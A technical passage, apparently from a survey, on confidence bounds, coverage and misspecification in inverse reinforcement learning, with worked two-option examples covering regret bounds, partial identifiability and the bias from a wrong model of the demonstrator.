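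Brown and Niekum tested the bounds on 200 random 9 × 9 grids with an optimal demonstrator. After one demonstration, the 95 percent bound averaged 0.94 and the 99 percent bound 1.14. After nine, they averaged 0.13 and 0.15. Raising the confidence level from 95 to 99 percent made the bound 16 to 22 percent larger, and eight more demonstrations made it about 86 percent smaller. An older guarantee, based on Hoeffding's inequality, gave a bound of 143 after one demonstration and would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older method because that method requires neither a prior nor a formula for the demonstrator's mistakes.

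The rationality parameter β also affects the size of the bound. In the two-option problem, doubling β halves both the estimated preference and the width of its interval, which narrows the interval more than lowering the confidence level from 95 to 80 percent does. On grids where the demonstrator acted randomly 20 percent of the time, Brown and Niekum's bounds tightened as β increased, and at β = 50 the bounds were often below the true regret.

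A bound that ignores how plausible each reward is can rank policies wrongly, as a simulated driving task shows. The learner saw one demonstration of safe driving with random lane changes and had to rank three policies: one that drove safely but preferred the right lane, one that ignored other cars, and one that tried to hit them. A worst-case bound over all feature weights ranked the safe policy last, with a possible regret of 5.51, compared with 4.11 for the policy that tried to hit cars. The worst-case reward for the safe policy put all the weight on lane position, where that policy differed most from the demonstration. The 95 percent value-at-risk bounds ranked the policies correctly, with 0.85 for the safe policy, 1.09 for the one that ignored other cars, and 2.44 for the one that tried to hit them.

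The bound can also guide the choice of policy. In another grid, a single demonstration showed that red cells were worse than white ones but not by how much. The policy for the most likely reward crossed some red cells. Brown and Niekum then changed that policy one state at a time, always choosing the change that most reduced the 99 percent bound. The final policy avoided red cells, which could have been much worse than white ones.

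### When the learner has seen enough

If the bound is too high, the learner can ask for another demonstration. In *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019), the learner calculates the value-at-risk of the regret from each possible starting state. It asks the demonstrator what to do in the state where the value-at-risk is highest, and stops asking when the highest value-at-risk is below a threshold.

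To keep the reward's arbitrary scale out of the threshold, Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide a policy's regret by the regret of acting at random:

normalised regret = (V∗ − V^π) / (V∗ − V^random)

The ratio divides a policy's loss relative to an optimal policy by the loss of a random policy, so an optimal policy scores 0 and a random one scores 1. The robot declares the demonstrations sufficient when the value-at-risk of this ratio falls below the user's threshold. A threshold of 0.3 at the 95 percent level means a 95 percent posterior probability that the robot's policy loses at most 30 percent of what a random policy would lose. To allow for the limited number of posterior samples, Trinh and colleagues use the exact binomial distribution, whereas Brown and Niekum used a normal approximation.

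This criterion does not penalise uncertainty about the reward that leaves the optimal policy unchanged. In the two-state problem, going to state 2 and staying there is optimal under every reward in the feasible set, so its regret is zero at every confidence level, even though the learner knows little about the reward.

On 5 × 5 grids with four features, Trinh and colleagues compared confidence levels of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99. Higher levels gave larger bounds, as expected, and at all three levels the bound exceeded the true normalised regret in almost every grid. The bounds were high with one or two demonstrations, but after five or six they were close to zero at every level, so the choice of level hardly mattered.

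They also tested the stopping rule at the 95 percent level, with thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5. In grid and driving tasks, it almost always stopped at the right time and needed at least 25 percent fewer demonstrations than a rule that checks the policy against held-out demonstrations. Stopping once the policy no longer changed required slightly fewer demonstrations in these tasks but was much less reliable, because consecutive demonstrations may repeat the same information. The robot needed about 13 percent fewer states when it chose which ones to ask about. A Hoeffding-based guarantee would require 1.6 million demonstrations for a threshold of 0.1 and a quarter as many for 0.2.

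Trinh and colleagues then asked 11 people to teach a simulated robot, using a threshold of 0.3. The robot stopped after seeing demonstrations in 22 percent of states in the grid task and 25 percent in the driving task, while under the two competing rules it needed 45 to 69 percent. Participants rated the resulting policies 4.3 and 4.2 out of 5, compared with 3.0 to 4.0 for the other rules, though the differences were not statistically significant. The study is good evidence that the method saves people effort. It provides little evidence about the 95 percent level, because a correct guarantee would allow about one failure in 20 and the study had only 11 participants.

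### Measuring a set by the loss it permits

Value-at-risk requires a posterior. A feasible set has no probabilities, but a learner can still measure its size by the damage it could do in a particular use. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe a use by the options x open to the learner and the loss L(r,x) from choosing x when the true reward is r. They define the uninformativeness of the evidence for that use as

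I = minₓ max_{r∈F} L(r,x)

This is the loss the learner cannot rule out even if it chooses as cautiously as possible.

The same set can have very different sizes by this measure. Take the half-square of rewards in the two-state problem:

- If the learner has to choose a policy for the same environment, it can copy the demonstrator and lose nothing, so I = 0.
- If it has to report the reward, with the largest error in either entry as the loss, its safest answer is (0, 0) and I = 1.
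- If it has to say how much better the demonstrator's policy is than staying in state 1 forever, starting from state 1, the answer is 9(r₂ − r₁). This can be anything from 0 to 18, so the safest answer is 9 and I = 9.

For the noisy demonstrator with β = 2, the learner can determine that r₂ − r₁ is 1.22, but not the individual values of r₁ and r₂. The difference is enough to answer the last question exactly, with a value of about 11.

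Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, makes this kind of comparison between two policies. It uses convex optimisation to find the smallest and largest differences in return over the feasible set. Its estimate is the midpoint, and its uninformativeness is half the range. In their example, Alice has preferences about balls, squares and triangles on a three-lane road, and the evidence is one set of demonstrations and five comparisons. This evidence allows differences between −0.62 and 1.02, so the estimate is 0.20, with a possible error of up to 0.82. The true difference was 0.39. A method that picked an arbitrary feasible reward could have been wrong by up to 1.64.

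With finite data, Rob-ReL's error is at most I + ε with probability at least 1−δ. The bound on the number of samples grows with 1/ε² and, apart from smaller factors, log(1/δ), so reducing δ again raises the bound less than reducing ε by the same factor. More data of the same kind reduce ε but not I. The theorem requires at least one reward that satisfies all the evidence with a margin. Regret is never negative, so no reward can do this if the demonstrator has to be exactly optimal. The analyst must therefore allow the demonstrator some regret.

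A cautious choice can help much more than it does in Alice's case. Suppose a learner plans in the demonstrator's own environment using an arbitrary feasible reward. It might pick a constant reward, under which every policy is optimal, and end up with a policy that earns nothing, when copying the demonstrator would have earned the maximum.

An analyst who finds the uninformativeness too high can collect different evidence or assume that the demonstrator is closer to optimal. Assuming a smaller slack shrinks the feasible set and never increases I, whatever the use. But the resulting value of I limits the actual loss only if the demonstrator is that close to optimal.

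## Coverage when the demonstrator model is right

If the demonstrator chooses exactly as the model assumes, a 95 percent credible region contains the true reward 95 percent of the time, averaged over rewards drawn from the prior. For a particular reward, the region may contain it in more or less than 95 percent of repeated samples.

### Average coverage and coverage for one reward

Suppose we draw a reward from the prior, simulate demonstrations from it, compute the credible region, and check whether the reward is inside. Over many repetitions, the share of successes is

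∫ p(R) Pr_R(R ∈ C(D)) dR = ∫ p(D) Pr(R ∈ C | D) dD = 1−α

The left side averages the coverage over rewards, and the middle averages the posterior probability over data sets. They are equal because both describe the same experiment. The posterior probability is 1−α for every data set, so the average coverage is exactly 1−α. This holds for any amount of data, even if many rewards fit the behaviour equally well.

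Coverage for a particular reward can differ greatly from the average. If the prior for θ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the demonstrations give a normally distributed estimate of θ with a standard error of 1, the posterior mean is half the estimate because the prior pulls it towards zero. The 95 percent credible region contains the true value 99 percent of the time if θ = 0, 78 percent if θ = 2, and 41 percent if θ = 3. Average coverage over the prior is still 95 percent because values like 3 are rare under the prior.

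Average coverage is also an easy test to pass. A region that consists of the same 95 percent of the prior regardless of the demonstrations has exactly 95 percent average coverage.

Pirlet, Bolland and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Inference for Estimating Generation Costs in Electricity Markets*, measured average coverage in a problem closely related to IRL. They inferred the running and start-up costs of 12 simulated power generators from a day's production schedule, using a neural network to approximate the posterior. To measure coverage, they drew 4,096 sets of costs from the prior, simulated a schedule from each, and counted how often the credible region contained the costs. Coverage was slightly below nominal for most credibility levels, so the approximate posterior was a little too narrow.

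The schedules revealed the running costs fairly precisely but gave almost no information about the start-up costs, whose posterior stayed close to the uniform prior from €500 to €10,000. Pirlet and colleagues rightly take this as a sign that the method works, since the network's posterior did not add information missing from the schedules. But an interval that leaves out the top 5 percent of that range would miss the true start-up cost every time for any generator that costs more than €9,525 to start, and the average coverage over all generators would not show this.

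### When the data determine the reward

The two kinds of coverage usually get closer with more data, because the bias from the prior shrinks faster than the width of the region. In the normal example, a hundred times as much data reduces the standard error to 0.1 and raises the coverage at θ = 3 from 41 to 94 percent.

The general result is the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. With n observations, the best estimate of a parameter is roughly normally distributed around the truth across data sets, with variance 1/(nI), where I is the information in one observation. By the theorem, the posterior is also roughly normal, with the same variance and centred on the estimate. An interval of 1.96 standard deviations either side of the estimate therefore holds about 95 percent of the posterior and covers the truth in about the same share of data sets. The theorem requires a correct model with a fixed number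 of parameters, data that can determine those parameters, a smooth likelihood, and a prior that gives some probability to values near the truth.

The two-option problem satisfies these conditions if the learner knows β. Let β = 1 and θ = log 3, so that the demonstrator chooses option a with probability 0.75, and let the learner see 20 choices. Under a flat prior, the interval between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the posterior contains θ whenever the demonstrator chooses option a between 11 and 18 times, which happens in 96.2 percent of data sets. Coverage can't be exactly 95 percent because the number of times the demonstrator chooses option a is a whole number.

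### When the learner doesn't know β

If the learner doesn't know β, it can determine only that βθ = 1.10, even with unlimited data, because the choice probability depends only on this product. A fairly careless demonstrator with a strong preference can behave exactly like a careful one with a weak preference. If β can be anything from 0.5 to 2, θ can be anything from 0.55 to 2.20.

A Bayesian learner still gets a single posterior. Let the prior be flat in θ and uniform in β between 0.5 and 2. For a given θ, a small range of products of width w corresponds to a range of β of width w/θ. The prior probability of that range is proportional to 1/θ, so once the learner knows the product, the posterior density is

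p(θ | βθ = 1.10) = 1/(θ log 4), for θ from 0.55 to 2.20

The density falls as θ rises, so the highest-density region starts at 0.55 and stops at the point c where it holds 95 percent of the probability:

log(c/0.55)/log 4 = 0.95, so c ≈ 2.05

Further data cannot move this limit. A demonstrator with θ = 2.20 and β = 0.5 produces exactly the behaviour the learner sees, but with enough data the region almost always excludes its reward. By a normal approximation, the region contains 2.20 in about one in five data sets of 1,000 choices, and in fewer than one in a thousand data sets of 10,000 choices. In the limit, coverage is 100 percent for demonstrators with β above 0.536 and zero for those below. Average coverage, weighted by the prior, is still 95 percent.

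Highest-density regions depend on the choice of coordinates, and so do the rewards they miss. If the learner computes the region for β and converts it to θ, the region runs from 0.59 to 2.20, which includes the strongest possible preferences but never covers the weakest.

Moon and Schorfheide (2012), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, prove the general result. They consider models in which the data determine some quantity φ, but φ does not determine the parameter θ that the analyst cares about. Here φ is the product βθ, and in a larger IRL problem it would be the demonstrator's policy. The prior has two parts:

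p(φ, θ) = p(φ) p(θ|φ)

The data enter only through φ, so they update the prior on φ but not p(θ|φ). With enough data, the posterior for θ is the prior p(θ|φ) over the identified set. A highest-density region then omits part of the set, while a standard confidence set extends slightly beyond it to allow for sampling error. Moon and Schorfheide recommend reporting an estimate of the identified set and describing p(θ|φ) alongside any credible region, so readers can see which part of the answer came from the prior.

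How much the omission matters depends on what the learner has to decide. A learner that only has to choose between a and b will choose a, because every θ between 0.55 and 2.20 is positive. A learner that has to decide whether a is worth an added penalty of 2.1, in the same units, would wrongly rule it out for the demonstrator with θ = 2.20.

### Covering the whole identified set

One remedy is to aim for a set that contains every reward in the identified set, since the true one is among them. Chen, Christensen and Tamer (2016), in *Monte Carlo Confidence Sets for Identified Sets*, show how to build such a set from ordinary posterior samples:

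1. Draw values of all the unknown parameters together from the posterior.
2. Calculate the likelihood of each draw.
3. Find the likelihood that 95 percent of the draws exceed.
4. Keep every combination of parameters whose likelihood is at least that high.

In the two-option problem, the draws are pairs (θ, β). All pairs with the same product have the same likelihood, so step 4 keeps or drops them together, as with θ = 2.20, β = 0.5 and θ = 1.10, β = 1. Chen and colleagues explain that the method works because the data always determine the likelihood, even when they don't determine the parameters. They prove that in large samples the set contains the whole identified set at the stated rate if the model is correct and satisfies some regularity conditions.

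With a flat prior on all the parameters, this set is also the highest-density region for the full parameter vector. Chen and colleagues point out that this doesn't contradict Moon and Schorfheide, because their own priors don't satisfy one of that paper's assumptions. In the two-option problem, the discrepancy arises when the learner averages over β to get a posterior for θ alone. More combinations of β and θ lie near the lower end of the range of θ than near the upper end, so averaging gives the lower end a higher density. The region for the pair involves no averaging, so it doesn't favor the lower end.

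To get an interval for θ without averaging, the learner can keep every θ that fits the data well for at least one allowed β. For a single parameter, Chen and colleagues use the chi-squared cutoff of 3.84 on twice the drop in log-likelihood. This is the familiar 1.96 standard errors applied to βθ. The resulting interval for θ runs from half the lower limit of βθ to twice the upper limit:

| Choices observed, three quarters for a | Interval for βθ | Interval for θ |
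|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.09 to 2.11 | 0.04 to 4.22 |
| 2,000 | 1.00 to 1.20 | 0.50 to 2.40 |
| Unlimited | 1.10 | 0.55 to 2.20 |

Covering the whole set is a slightly stronger requirement than covering the true θ. The interval misses a true value at the top of the range only if the estimate of βθ is too low, and one at the bottom only if it is too high, so 1.645 standard errors are enough for 95 percent coverage of any single value when the range is wide compared with the sampling error. With 2,000 choices, this makes the interval only slightly narrower, running from 0.51 to 2.37. In their simulations, Chen and colleagues also found negligible differences in length between intervals for the set and existing intervals for the true value. They applied their methods to a model of airline competition with 17 partially identified parameters and a trade model with 46.

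Another method, from *Semiparametric Bayesian Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2022), starts with a 95 percent credible set for the choice probabilities and collects every parameter value compatible with some choice probabilities in that set. Because the data determine the choice probabilities, their credible set has the right coverage in large samples, and the final set then contains the identified set at least 95 percent of the time. The final set may be larger than necessary, but in the limit it doesn't depend on the shape of the prior.

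In IRL, this means taking the union of the feasible sets of all plausible policies. PIRLO's outer set, for an optimal demonstrator, applies the same idea to uncertain transitions. *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function* (2012) describes a convex identified set by how far it extends in each direction, and builds a credible set for the whole identified set without needing a prior on the partially identified parameter. The paper also confirms that a credible set for the parameter itself remains too small.

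### Using many priors at once

Giacomini and Kitagawa (2021) keep the Bayesian framework but do not commit to a single p(θ|φ), the part of the prior that cannot be updated by data. They put a prior on φ and consider every p(θ|φ) that respects the identified set. This gives the analyst lower and upper bounds on each posterior probability. A robust credible region must contain at least 95 percent of the posterior probability under every one of these priors.

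With unlimited data in the two-option problem, the original prior gives a 57 percent probability that θ is above 1. Other priors can give any probability from 0 to 100 percent, because one may put all its weight at 0.55 and another at 2.20. Every prior gives a 100 percent probability that θ is above 0.5. Comparing the range of probabilities across priors therefore shows which conclusions come from the demonstrations and which depend on the learner's assumptions.

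The resulting region also works as a confidence set. *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (2021) lists Giacomini and Kitagawa among several authors whose methods give asymptotically valid confidence sets for the identified set. However, the method discards good prior information along with bad. If earlier experiments suggest that people's β is usually close to 1, a learner may reasonably prefer a single prior that reflects this, as long as it doesn't present the result as something learned from the new demonstrations.

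### Recent constructions for rewards

If the demonstrator follows a softmax model with known noise, its behaviour determines the difference in return between any two policies in the same environment, even though potential shaping leaves the reward itself undetermined. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) construct confidence intervals for these differences in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. They use log π(a|s) in place of the reward because it produces the same behaviour and the same differences in return.

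Both π and the transition probabilities are estimates, often from flexible machine-learning models whose output is more stable but somewhat biased. Van der Laan and colleagues calculate how a small error in either one would change the final estimate, and add a correction that removes the leading part of the resulting error. The interval then has the right coverage in large samples, provided the models' errors shrink fast enough as the sample grows. The method fixes the noise level at 1, so all values are in units of the demonstrator's noise. In the two-option problem, the interval would cover βθ, which the data determine, but θ itself would remain undetermined.

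They also give intervals for the reward itself after a normalisation, such as setting the reward for doing nothing to zero in every state. If the demonstrator's true reward meets this condition, the interval covers it. Otherwise, the interval covers a different reward that explains the same behaviour. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, similarly use least squares to pick one of the compatible rewards. Their error bounds apply to that reward, and they state that picking it doesn't remove the ambiguity.

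Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, treat unknown rationality directly, in two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss. Both players choose noisily with the same temperature τ, which is 1/β. Rewards are linear in known features with weights θ, and the players' behaviour must satisfy

Xθ = τy

X contains differences in expected features between actions, and y contains the logarithms of ratios of action probabilities. Doubling both θ and τ leaves the action probabilities unchanged, which is the same ambiguity as before. Virk and colleagues remove it by assuming they know the length of θ. This determines both θ and τ, provided X has full rank and the players don't choose completely at random.

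If X lacks full rank, several weight vectors remain possible even with a known length. The paper then keeps every pair (θ, τ) of the right length for which the estimated versions of the two sides nearly agree:

‖X̂θ − τŷ‖² ≤ κ

With a large enough tolerance κ, this set contains the entire identified set with probability at least 1−δ. Choosing κ requires an upper limit on τ, because errors in ŷ matter more when τ is large, and a lower limit on how often the players take each action. The result also relies heavily on the assumption about the length of θ. In the two-option problem, a learner who knew this length would know θ except for its sign. The paper's main experiments measure the error of point estimates, so they don't show how often the set contains the truth in practice.

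A learner can also shrink the identified set by watching the demonstrator in several environments. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose the next environment from a fixed list, and build an ellipsoid around its current reward estimate:

(θ_k − θ)ᵀ H_k (θ_k − θ) ≤ b_k²

θ_k is the estimate after k rounds, and H_k measures how much information those rounds have given about each direction of θ. The ellipsoid is narrow where the demonstrations were informative. In any direction that no environment reveals it has no limit at all, so it doesn't repeat the mistake of the credible region for θ. With probability at least 1−δ, it contains the demonstrator's reward in every round after a warm-up, even though the learner picks each environment in light of earlier results. The theorem assumes linear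 rewards and a known temperature.

The formula can require a warm-up of more than 90,000 rounds, even if every round is as informative as possible. This is the case for tasks with ten steps and deterministic transitions, feature vectors of length at most 1, a temperature of 1, five identifiable dimensions, ten demonstrations per round and δ = 0.05. Villin and colleagues describe their bound as conservative and report that their method for choosing environments performs well after a much shorter warm-up. This result is useful for finding a reward that transfers, but the ellipsoid still has no proven coverage level at realistic sample sizes. The learner also has to estimate H_k, because it depends on the unknown true reward.

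### Measured coverage

Proofs of coverage mostly concern large samples, but simulation can check smaller ones. Chan, Sandholtz and Yousefi (2026) ran one of the most direct tests in *Uncertainty Quantification in Data-Driven Inverse Optimization via Bayesian Inference*. Inverse optimisation infers an optimisation problem's objective from observed solutions, so it resembles IRL without the sequence of states. Their decision-maker chooses 20 quantities to minimise a weighted sum, under constraints that change with each decision. The learner knows the constraints and infers the weights.

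Chan and colleagues consider two kinds of mistake. In the first, the decision-maker finds the best solution and the learner sees it with random noise. In the second, the weights vary randomly around the true ones before each decision, and the decision-maker then optimises perfectly. The learner has a uniform prior over the direction of the weight vector and estimates both the direction and the amount of noise. It can estimate both because the length of the weight vector is fixed at 1, so noise and scale can't be confused.

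They tested 40 settings, combining the two kinds of mistake with linear and quadratic constraints, two noise levels, and five sample sizes from 50 to 1,000 decisions. In each setting, they simulated 100 data sets and computed a 95 percent credible region for each. The region contained the true weights in 93 to 99 percent of data sets, depending on the setting, and in 95.6 percent overall. With 100 data sets per setting, the observed coverage of an exact 95 percent procedure would typically fall within about four points of 95, so the variation between settings is no more than chance would produce.

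With linear constraints and the lower level of noise in the observed solutions, the posterior's angular spread fell from 43 degrees after 50 decisions to 3 degrees after 1,000, and coverage was 95 percent in both cases. The regions therefore didn't reach this coverage simply by being large.

This is good evidence for the regular case. It measures coverage for a fixed truth, which is harder to achieve than coverage averaged over the prior, but Chan and colleagues tested only one true vector, with all 20 weights equal. The uniform prior and much of their method for generating constraints also treat every direction alike. In a perfectly symmetric problem, every true direction would have the same coverage, which would equal the prior average of 95 percent even in small samples. The real test isn't perfectly symmetric, but its partial symmetry may help explain why coverage was so good after only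 50 decisions. A prior that favoured some directions could do worse.

Coverage also depends on the constraints changing. With linear constraints, many different weights lead to the same best solution, and new constraints help distinguish them. Chan and colleagues prove that the posterior concentrates on the true weights when the constraints vary enough. If the decision-maker faced the same constraints every time, several weight vectors would remain possible, and coverage for some of them could fall to zero, as in the two-option problem. An IRL learner that watches one demonstrator in one environment is usually closer to this fixed-constraint case.

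Few IRL studies report coverage of the reward. Trinh and colleagues' regret bounds held in almost every simulated grid, but a bound on regret can hold even when the region misses the true reward. AVRIL's intervals missed the true reward far more often than their nominal level allows, which shows that a poor approximation to the posterior can make coverage poor even without any ambiguity about the model.

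All of these tests generate behaviour from a known rule. Chan and colleagues tested each algorithm on the kind of data it was built for, either noisy solutions or varying weights. Pirlet and colleagues simulated schedules from the same model they used for inference, and they acknowledge that comparing predicted with observed schedules therefore checks self-consistency and can't detect a wrong model. High coverage in such a test means that the prior, the sampler and the construction of the region work together properly. A human demonstrator may follow some other rule, and then neither the average guarantee nor the large-sample theorem applies.

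## Why a wrong demonstrator model moves the region off the true reward

No demonstrator model is exactly right for people. Skalse and Abate point out that a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science and psychology, while most IRL algorithms assume some form of noisy optimality. A learner with a wrong model can still compute a posterior and a credible region in the usual way. With enough demonstrations the region shrinks, but usually around a reward the demonstrator doesn't have.

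### The reward that predicts best

Let π_E(a|s) be the demonstrator's real choice probabilities, and let π_R(a|s) be the probabilities that the learner's model predicts for a candidate reward R. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the prediction is from the behaviour:

KL(R) = Σₛ w(s) Σₐ π_E(a|s) log( π_E(a|s) / π_R(a|s) )

Here w(s) is the share of observations that come from state s. The divergence is zero if the prediction is exactly right in every observed state, and positive otherwise. It equals the log-likelihood that R loses per observation, on average, compared with a perfect prediction. After n observations, the likelihoods of two rewards therefore differ by a factor of roughly

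L(D|R₁) / L(D|R₂) ≈ exp( n (KL(R₂) − KL(R₁)) )

This factor grows exponentially with n while the ratio of prior probabilities stays fixed, so the posterior concentrates around the reward with the smallest divergence. If the model is right, the true reward has zero divergence and no other reward can do better. If the model is wrong, another reward often predicts the behaviour better than the true one, and the posterior moves towards that reward. Statisticians call the best-predicting value the pseudo-true value.

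*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) describes the same limit without probabilities. With unlimited data, the learner arrives at a reward that would produce the observed behaviour if the assumed model were true.

Several rewards may predict the demonstrations equally well, in which case the posterior spreads over all of them in proportion to the prior. A wider posterior does not necessarily include the true reward. In the noisy two-state problem, the feasible rewards for β = 2 and β = 4 lie on parallel lines, so a learner that assumes the wrong β spreads its posterior along a line that doesn't contain the true reward.

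### The large-sample theorem for wrong models

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, work out the shape of the posterior in the limit. They assume a smooth model with a fixed number of parameters, a single closest value θ∗, a prior that gives some probability to values near θ∗, and data that can tell θ∗ apart from distant values. Under these conditions,

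sup_U | Pr(θ ∈ U | D) − N(θ̂, (nK)⁻¹)(U) | → 0

θ̂ is the maximum-likelihood estimate, and K is the curvature of the divergence at θ∗. N(θ̂, (nK)⁻¹)(U) is the probability that a normal distribution with that mean and variance gives to the set U. In words, the posterior probability of every set approaches the probability under a normal distribution centred on the estimate, with a spread proportional to 1/√n.

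The region therefore shrinks at the same rate as under a correct model. The estimate converges to θ∗, which is a fixed distance from the true value. Once the region's radius is well below that distance, the region almost never contains the true reward.

The theorem also reveals a problem with the width. Over repeated data sets, the variance of the estimate is

K⁻¹ B K⁻¹ / n

where B is the variance of the gradient of one observation's log-likelihood at θ∗. This is the sandwich variance, named for the B between two copies of K⁻¹. Under a correct model B equals K, so the formula reduces to the posterior variance K⁻¹/n. Under a wrong model the two can differ, and then a 95 percent credible region doesn't even contain θ∗ in 95 percent of data sets.

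In Kleijn and van der Vaart's example, a learner estimates a mean and assumes that each measurement has a standard deviation of 1. If the real standard deviation is 3, the 95 percent region contains the mean in only 49 percent of data sets. If the real standard deviation is 0.5, the region almost always contains the mean. Coverage can come arbitrarily close to 0 or 1, even though the region has the right centre.

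### A demonstrator who is noisier than assumed

In the two-option problem, a demonstrator with θ = 2.20 and β = 0.5 chooses option a 75 percent of the time, which gives log-odds of 1.10. A learner who assumes β = 1 takes these log-odds as its estimate of θ, which is half the true value.

With 15 choices of a in 20, the approximate 95 percent interval is 0.09 to 2.11, which just misses the true reward of 2.20, although the exact posterior interval, 0.18 to 2.30, just includes it. With 1,500 in 2,000, the approximate interval is 1.00 to 1.20, and the true reward is more than 20 standard errors from the centre. Under the learner's model, a demonstrator with a reward of 2.20 would choose a 90 percent of the time, which is a divergence of 0.092 from the observed 75 percent. This makes the true reward about 6 times less likely than 1.10 after 20 choices, and about 10⁸⁰ times less likely after 2,000.

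The learner infers the direction of the preference correctly but not its strength. It will choose a on the demonstrator's behalf, but it would give up a to avoid an added penalty of 1.5 that the demonstrator would rather accept. The error takes the same form in larger maximum-causal-entropy problems, where behaviour depends only on the product of β and the reward, so a wrong β multiplies the inferred reward by the true β divided by the assumed one. Villin and colleagues find that their guarantees for new environments still hold if the assumed temperature is wrong, but with an additional error proportional to the demonstrator's suboptimality.

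### A habit that looks like a preference

Now suppose β really is 1, but the demonstrator has a habit of choosing b, perhaps because b comes first on the menu. The true θ is 0.3, so the demonstrator slightly prefers a and would choose it 57 percent of the time without the habit. The habit lowers the log-odds of a by 0.7, to −0.4, so the demonstrator chooses a only 40 percent of the time. The learner's model doesn't include the habit, so its estimate of θ converges to −0.4.

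The table gives the interval when the observed share of a equals its expected value, and how often the interval contains the true value of 0.3, using a normal approximation.

| Choices observed | Typical 95% interval | Coverage at 95% | Coverage at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −1.29 to 0.49 | 66% | 85% |
| 50 | −0.97 to 0.17 | 32% | 56% |
| 100 | −0.80 to 0.00 | 7% | 20% |
| 200 | −0.68 to −0.12 | 0.2% | 1% |

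Adding data lowers the coverage. With 20 choices, the interval is wide enough to include the true value most of the time, but with 200 it almost never includes it. The interval at 200 choices also lies entirely below zero, so the learner concludes that the demonstrator prefers b.

A higher confidence level delays this only briefly. The error stays at 0.7, but that is 1.5 standard errors at 20 choices, 4.9 at 200 and 15 at 2,000. Keeping 0.3 inside a typical interval would require a confidence level of about 99.9999 percent at 200 choices and an α below 10⁻⁵² at 2,000.

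Bounds on regret also fail. After 200 typical choices, the learner assigns a probability of only 0.3 percent to a being better. The 99 percent value-at-risk for the regret of always choosing b is therefore zero, although the true regret is 0.3 per choice. A learner that collects demonstrations until its bound is low enough will stop here, confident in the wrong option.

In a post on the Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans describe a similar effect in a small sequential problem. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task that she cares about, and she puts it off until the last day. The learner assumes that Alice is optimal apart from random noise of unknown size. An optimal agent would do the task at once or never, so each day of waiting counts as evidence that Alice doesn't care. After six days, the learner assigns a very high probability to the task being worth less to her than the effort.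 When Alice does the task, the learner attributes the whole sequence to noise, and its estimate returns to roughly where it started. A second learner, whose model allows for people who give too much weight to the present, never assigns a high probability to Alice not caring.

### Correcting the width

A common response to a model that may be wrong is to replace the posterior variance with the sandwich variance. *Risk of Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models, and the Sandwich Covariance Matrix* shows that a normal distribution with this variance, centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate, generally gives better inferences about the pseudo-true value in large samples. But changing the variance does not move the centre towards the true value.

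The correction changes nothing for either the noisy demonstrator or the habitual one. Their choices are independent and the learner's model can match the frequency of those choices exactly, so B and K both equal p(1−p), where p is the probability of choosing a. In large samples, the intervals already have the right width for the values they are centred on.

The correction would matter if, for example, the habitual demonstrator made each decision once and then repeated it three times, so that a record of 200 choices contained only 50 decisions. A learner that treats all 200 choices as independent gets an interval of −0.68 to −0.12, and intervals computed this way contain −0.4 in only about 67 percent of data sets. Grouping the repeated choices and using the sandwich variance doubles the standard error and widens the interval to −0.97 to 0.17. Intervals computed with this correction contain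 −0.4 in about 95 percent of data sets, as they should, but this one still excludes 0.3.

Statisticians have long criticised the correction on these grounds. *On the So-Called "Huber Sandwich Estimator" and "Robust Standard Errors"* (2012) argues that if a model is seriously wrong, the sandwich estimator may help with the variance, but the parameters are likely to be meaningless. King and Roberts (2015), in *How Robust Standard Errors Expose Methodological Problems They Do Not Fix*, treat a large gap between the ordinary and corrected standard errors as a sign that the model needs fixing. This check is sensible, but it would not detect the habit, because the two errors agree in that case.

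Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2024) ask in *True and Pseudo-True Parameters* when a Bayesian who admits that the model may be wrong should still end up certain of the pseudo-true value. For the class of priors they study, the Bayesian must assume in advance that the model's error is negligible, and small changes to the prior can remove that certainty. The narrow interval around −0.4 depends on the same kind of assumption, because the data show only that the preference and the habit add up to −0.4, and the learner has assumed that the habit is zero.

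### Why a good fit doesn't show coverage

A wrong model can still predict the demonstrator's choices correctly. In the habit example, the learner's reward of −0.4 predicts that the demonstrator will choose option a 40 percent of the time, which matches the demonstrator's behavior. More choices under the same conditions would not reveal the error. Under the learner's model, the true reward of 0.3 predicts 57 percent, so an analyst who compared rewards by fit would reject the true one. The error would show up only if something removed the habit, such as a reordered menu. The demonstrator would then choose option a 57 percent of the time, while the learner's model would still predict 40 percent.

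A perfect fit is often guaranteed in larger problems too. Skalse and Abate note that any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability is Boltzmann-rational for some reward. If the reward can take any form, a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality will therefore find a reward that fits such a demonstrator exactly, however strange the real decision process is. Andrews and colleagues make the same point about models with as many parameters as independent facts to explain. These models always fit, so the fit is no evidence that they are right.

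Restricting the reward, for example to a weighted sum of a few features, makes a misfit possible. A large misfit shows that something is wrong, but the problem may be the restriction rather than the demonstrator model. A small misfit is less informative. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on boring work to reach an important goal on day 100. A learner who concludes that the person enjoys boring work predicts the behaviour correctly on 99 percent of days. A learner who understands the goal but makes small errors about how the work leads to it could easily predict fewer days correctly.

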